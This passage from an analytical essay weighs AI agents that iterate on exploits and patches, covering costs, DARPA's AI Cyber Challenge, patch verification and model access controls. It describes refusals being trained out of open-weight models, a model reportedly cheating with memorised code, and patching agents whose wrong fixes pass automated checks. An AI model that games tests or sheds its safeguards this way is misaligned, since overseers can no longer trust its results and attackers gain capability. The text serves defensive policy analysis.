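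Measured costs vary widely. ExploitGym's results imply $259 per success for GPT-5.5 without standard defences and far more with them, and the money spent on Chrome produced no successes. Downloadable models can be much cheaper to run. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a 100-million-token attempt on its simulated networks at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model did not get as far.

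If exploits are getting cheaper, they should also become more common, and Google's counts suggest they have. Help Net Security reports that newly disclosed flaws and exploits nearly doubled between January and August 2026. Exploits for zero-days reached 22 in August, compared with an average of 8 a month in 2025. These counts don't identify the cause, though. Defenders using the same models also disclose more flaws, and attackers can use each disclosure to develop exploits.

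### Objections from practice

Critics may doubt that success on a copy carries over to a live target, which can have different settings, extra defences and staff watching it. A live server's responses also seldom show why an attack failed. This objection is serious for attacks on one organisation but weaker when the attacker can choose among thousands of targets, because an exploit that works on 1% of 25,000 installations still works on 250.

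Retries on a live network also create activity that defenders can detect, but attackers can avoid most of it by practising on a copy first. The objection is much stronger for agents that adapt inside a victim's network, although Guru and colleagues found few accounts using Claude that way. They found that 84.4% of the accounts used it to help avoid detection, so attackers are also working on this problem.

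A third objection is that exploit writing is only one part of an attack. Google's analysts say that the mechanics of intrusions have not changed and still include stolen passwords and systems without the latest patches. If exploit writing takes a share f of the total work and the loop makes it s times faster, the whole attack becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − f + f/s)

If writing the exploit takes 30% of an attack's time, making that step instant speeds up the whole attack by a factor of only 1.4. If it takes 80% of the time, making it ten times faster speeds up the attack by a factor of 3.6.

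The objection limits how much the repair loop raises the risk but doesn't rule out an increase, because the effect depends on the kind of attack. A group that logs in with stolen passwords gains little from better exploits. Anthropic argues that attacks based on newly released patches were limited by the scarce expertise needed to work out what a patch had fixed. Claude Mythos Preview built working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches without human help. From 21 patches for the core of Windows, whose source code is not public, it built 8 complete attacks that took over the system. AISI's simulated networks show that agents can also do other parts of an attack, so a loop may speed up several steps.

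### Defenders can run the same loop

The most hopeful objection is that defenders have the same models and can find the flaws first. The best-known results come from Mozilla, whose agents, running on Mythos Preview, found 271 of the security bugs it fixed in Firefox 150, including one in 20-year-old code. An earlier search with Opus 4.6 led to 22 fixes.

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that better automated bug-finding will favour defenders in the long run. Attackers had an advantage because they could put months of expert work into finding one bug that automated tools had missed. If machines can find every bug that people can, defenders can also find these bugs without months of expert work, and then fix them. The argument depends on defenders looking first and being able to fix what they find. Many projects have far fewer people than Mozilla, where more than 100 contributed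 code to the fixes.

DARPA, the US defence research agency, tested the whole defensive process in its AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition. In the final, in August 2025, seven systems worked without human help for about 143 hours on real open-source software in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that together the systems found 54 of the flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), up from 37% and 25% in the semifinal a year earlier. They took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch and cost about $152 per task.

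The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18, of which the systems patched 11. All 11 were in Java code, and CyberScoop notes that the systems patched none of the six in C. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis of the competition, counts 25 real flaws and 12 patches.

All seven systems used a repair loop for patching. They wrote a patch, built the program, checked whether the input that had triggered the flaw still triggered it, and sent any failures back to the model. Six of the systems also ran the project's own tests. The winner scored nearly 80% more than the runner-up, but Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the score differences to reliability, because several other systems broke down during the week. One project needed about a terabyte of disk space. The scores therefore understate what some of the methods could have done on more reliable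 systems.

These systems are more than a year old, and developers have since put patching agents into regular use. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Google DeepMind's CodeMender contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in its first six months. Google has since connected CodeMender to OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for testing open-source software, so maintainers receive a proposed patch with the bug report.

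### Why a patch is harder to check than an exploit

A single successful run proves that an exploit works, but no amount of testing can prove that a patch does, because tests cover only a sample of the possible attacks and of the program's legitimate uses.

Suppose a website crashes when a visitor asks for a list with zero items per page. One request is enough to prove that the flaw exists. A programmer could add a check to the search page, but the order history would still crash if it used the same code. Refusing every request for fewer than ten items would stop the crash everywhere, but would also reject visitors who want five. Both patches would pass if the only test were the original request.

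Khurana and Jain (2025), in *SoK*, set out a five-level scale for checking a fix:

| Level | What the check covers |
|---|---|
| 1 | The program still runs |
| 2 | The original exploit fails |
| 3 | The program's other functions still work |
| 4 | The patch has not added new flaws |
| 5 | The patch removes the root cause and stops variants of the attack |

An automated loop can handle the second level about as easily as an attacker can test an exploit, but passing it establishes little. *The History Is the Detector*, a paper from September 2026, describes a system that patched 23 flaws and passed the check on all of them. Each exploit worked before the patch, failed after it, and worked again once the system removed the patch. According to the paper, this does not measure whether the patches were correct.

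Patches that pass every automatic check can still be wrong. Zhang and colleagues had two simpler agents, both using a model from early 2025, patch the planted flaws from DARPA's competition. Experts reviewed the patches that passed every check and found that 20 of Claude Code's 53 (38%) and 26 of the other agent's 57 (46%) were wrong. Some treated only the symptom, for example by cutting off an endless calculation after a fixed number of steps. One stopped an image program from crashing but gave the edges of pictures the wrong colours. The competition's top two systems did better, with 16–21% of their patches wrong.

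Newer agents still have this problem. *PatchBench* (2026) checks whether a patched program produces the right results on harmless inputs. Leaving out that check would have raised the agents' scores by 4.7 to 11.3 points, including 9.4 points for an agent using GPT-5.6 Sol.

One remedy is to let an attacking agent test the patch. *P2Patch* (2026) treats every accepted patch as a new target and adds each successful attack to the tests, much as counterexample-guided synthesis does. Across 101 known flaws, the attacking agent got around an accepted patch in 41% of runs. With these extra rounds, the share of hidden attack tests that the patches handled rose from 78% to 85% on one measure and from 42% to 63% on another. The extra rounds make defence stronger but slower, and they still don't prove that a patch is complete.

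Mistakes can also be more serious for defenders than for attackers. An attacker whose exploit fails can try again, but a defender who accepts a bad patch may tell users they are safe when they are not. Repairing a program during an attack is even riskier. Ciocarlie and colleagues warn that a hasty repair can be worse than a crash if it lets the attacker past an access check.

Defenders have advantages that partly offset this. They can look for flaws before releasing the software, and one good change can stop many attacks. Mozilla's agents repeatedly tried a method of escaping the browser's sandbox that had worked for outside researchers, but a design change blocked every attempt. The loop probably helps defenders most before release. Once they publish a fix, attackers have the advantage until users install it.

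### Limiting access to the model

Account checks and safety filters interrupt the model's part of the loop. They can be very effective. For example, OpenAI's default filters stopped every GPT-5.5 attempt in ExploitGym. But security professionals make many of the same requests as attackers, so a filter strict enough to stop attackers will also obstruct legitimate security work.

Developers now restrict who can use their most capable models for cybersecurity work. Anthropic blocks clearly prohibited requests, such as writing ransomware, and requires users to go through a verification programme for riskier work that could help attackers or defenders. It also studied Mythos Preview's attack capabilities before offering the model more widely. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models best at exploiting flaws.

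Autonomy is now a warning sign in itself. The most dangerous group in Guru and colleagues' sample stood out for how it linked its techniques, so Anthropic is developing ways to detect long chains of autonomous actions as well as individual forbidden requests.

A provider can also look for repeated failures, because the error messages return to the model through the provider's servers. But ordinary debugging looks much the same. Suppose 100 of a million coding sessions are attacks, and a detector classifies 99% of sessions of either kind correctly. It would catch 99 attacks but also flag about 10,000 innocent sessions. Repeated failures are therefore a better reason to review a session than to ban a user.

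### What downloadable models change

None of these controls works on a model that an attacker runs privately. Once a model's weights are published, the developer can no longer monitor use, ban accounts or withdraw the model, and users can train away its refusals. Anthropic weakened GLM-5.3's refusals while the model kept most of its other abilities.

There may be few safeguards to remove anyway. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the next version, GLM-5.3, refused none of 13 attack scenarios in tests by Irregular and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from a downloadable model.

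Controls on the leading models therefore delay attackers' access to similar capabilities. In *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (October 2026), Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, the best downloadable model on its cyber index, matched the scores that leading closed models had reached 6–7 months earlier. AISI had estimated a gap of 4–7 months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. These estimates use different models and tests, so they do not show that the gap has grown.

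A Lyptus Research study, described in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, found that the length of attack tasks leading models could complete had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. At that rate, the best downloadable model, which lags the best closed one by 6–7 months, can handle tasks a little less than half as long. The difference may be smaller on individual tests. On ExploitBench, Anthropic recorded 50 successes in 410 attempts for GLM-5.3 and 56 for Mythos Preview, which had appeared four months earlier.

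Z.ai temporarily restricted access to GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company trained the model partly by letting it practise cyber tasks, then delayed releasing its weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. Two weeks is enough for selected partners to fix some urgent flaws, but not for everyone else to install the fixes.

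### Making the loop less useful

Other responses work whichever model the attacker has. Faster patching shortens the time in which an exploit is useful. If a loop needs 12 to 48 hours to turn a public fix into an attack, an update that arrives a week after the fix is published leaves users exposed for at least five days. Epoch AI recommends delivering fixes sooner after they become public and not publishing fixes together if an attacker could combine the flaws. Rushing also carries risk, because some automatic patches are wrong and a rushed update gets less testing.

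Defenders can also make the attacker's copy less accurate. Moving-target defence gives each installation a different arrangement of memory or other internal details, so that an exploit built for one fails on the others. Ciocarlie and colleagues explain that few organisations use it widely because it takes scarce expertise and can slow programs down. They expect agents to make it more practical but do not test this.

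On live networks, defenders can watch for repeated failures and block the source before the next attempt. AISI's simulated networks let attackers retry without being blocked, which made them easier than real ones. But blocking doesn't stop an exploit that the attacker perfected elsewhere and that works the first time.

Capability tests help developers and governments decide when to introduce the other measures, though the tests do not interfere with the loop themselves. They need large token budgets, as AISI's results showed. In the Lyptus study, raising the limit from two million to ten million tokens increased the length of the tasks GPT-5.3 Codex could complete from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours. The tests also need new targets. When Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws planted in open-source code, the model used code it had memorized in training in about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular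 examined.
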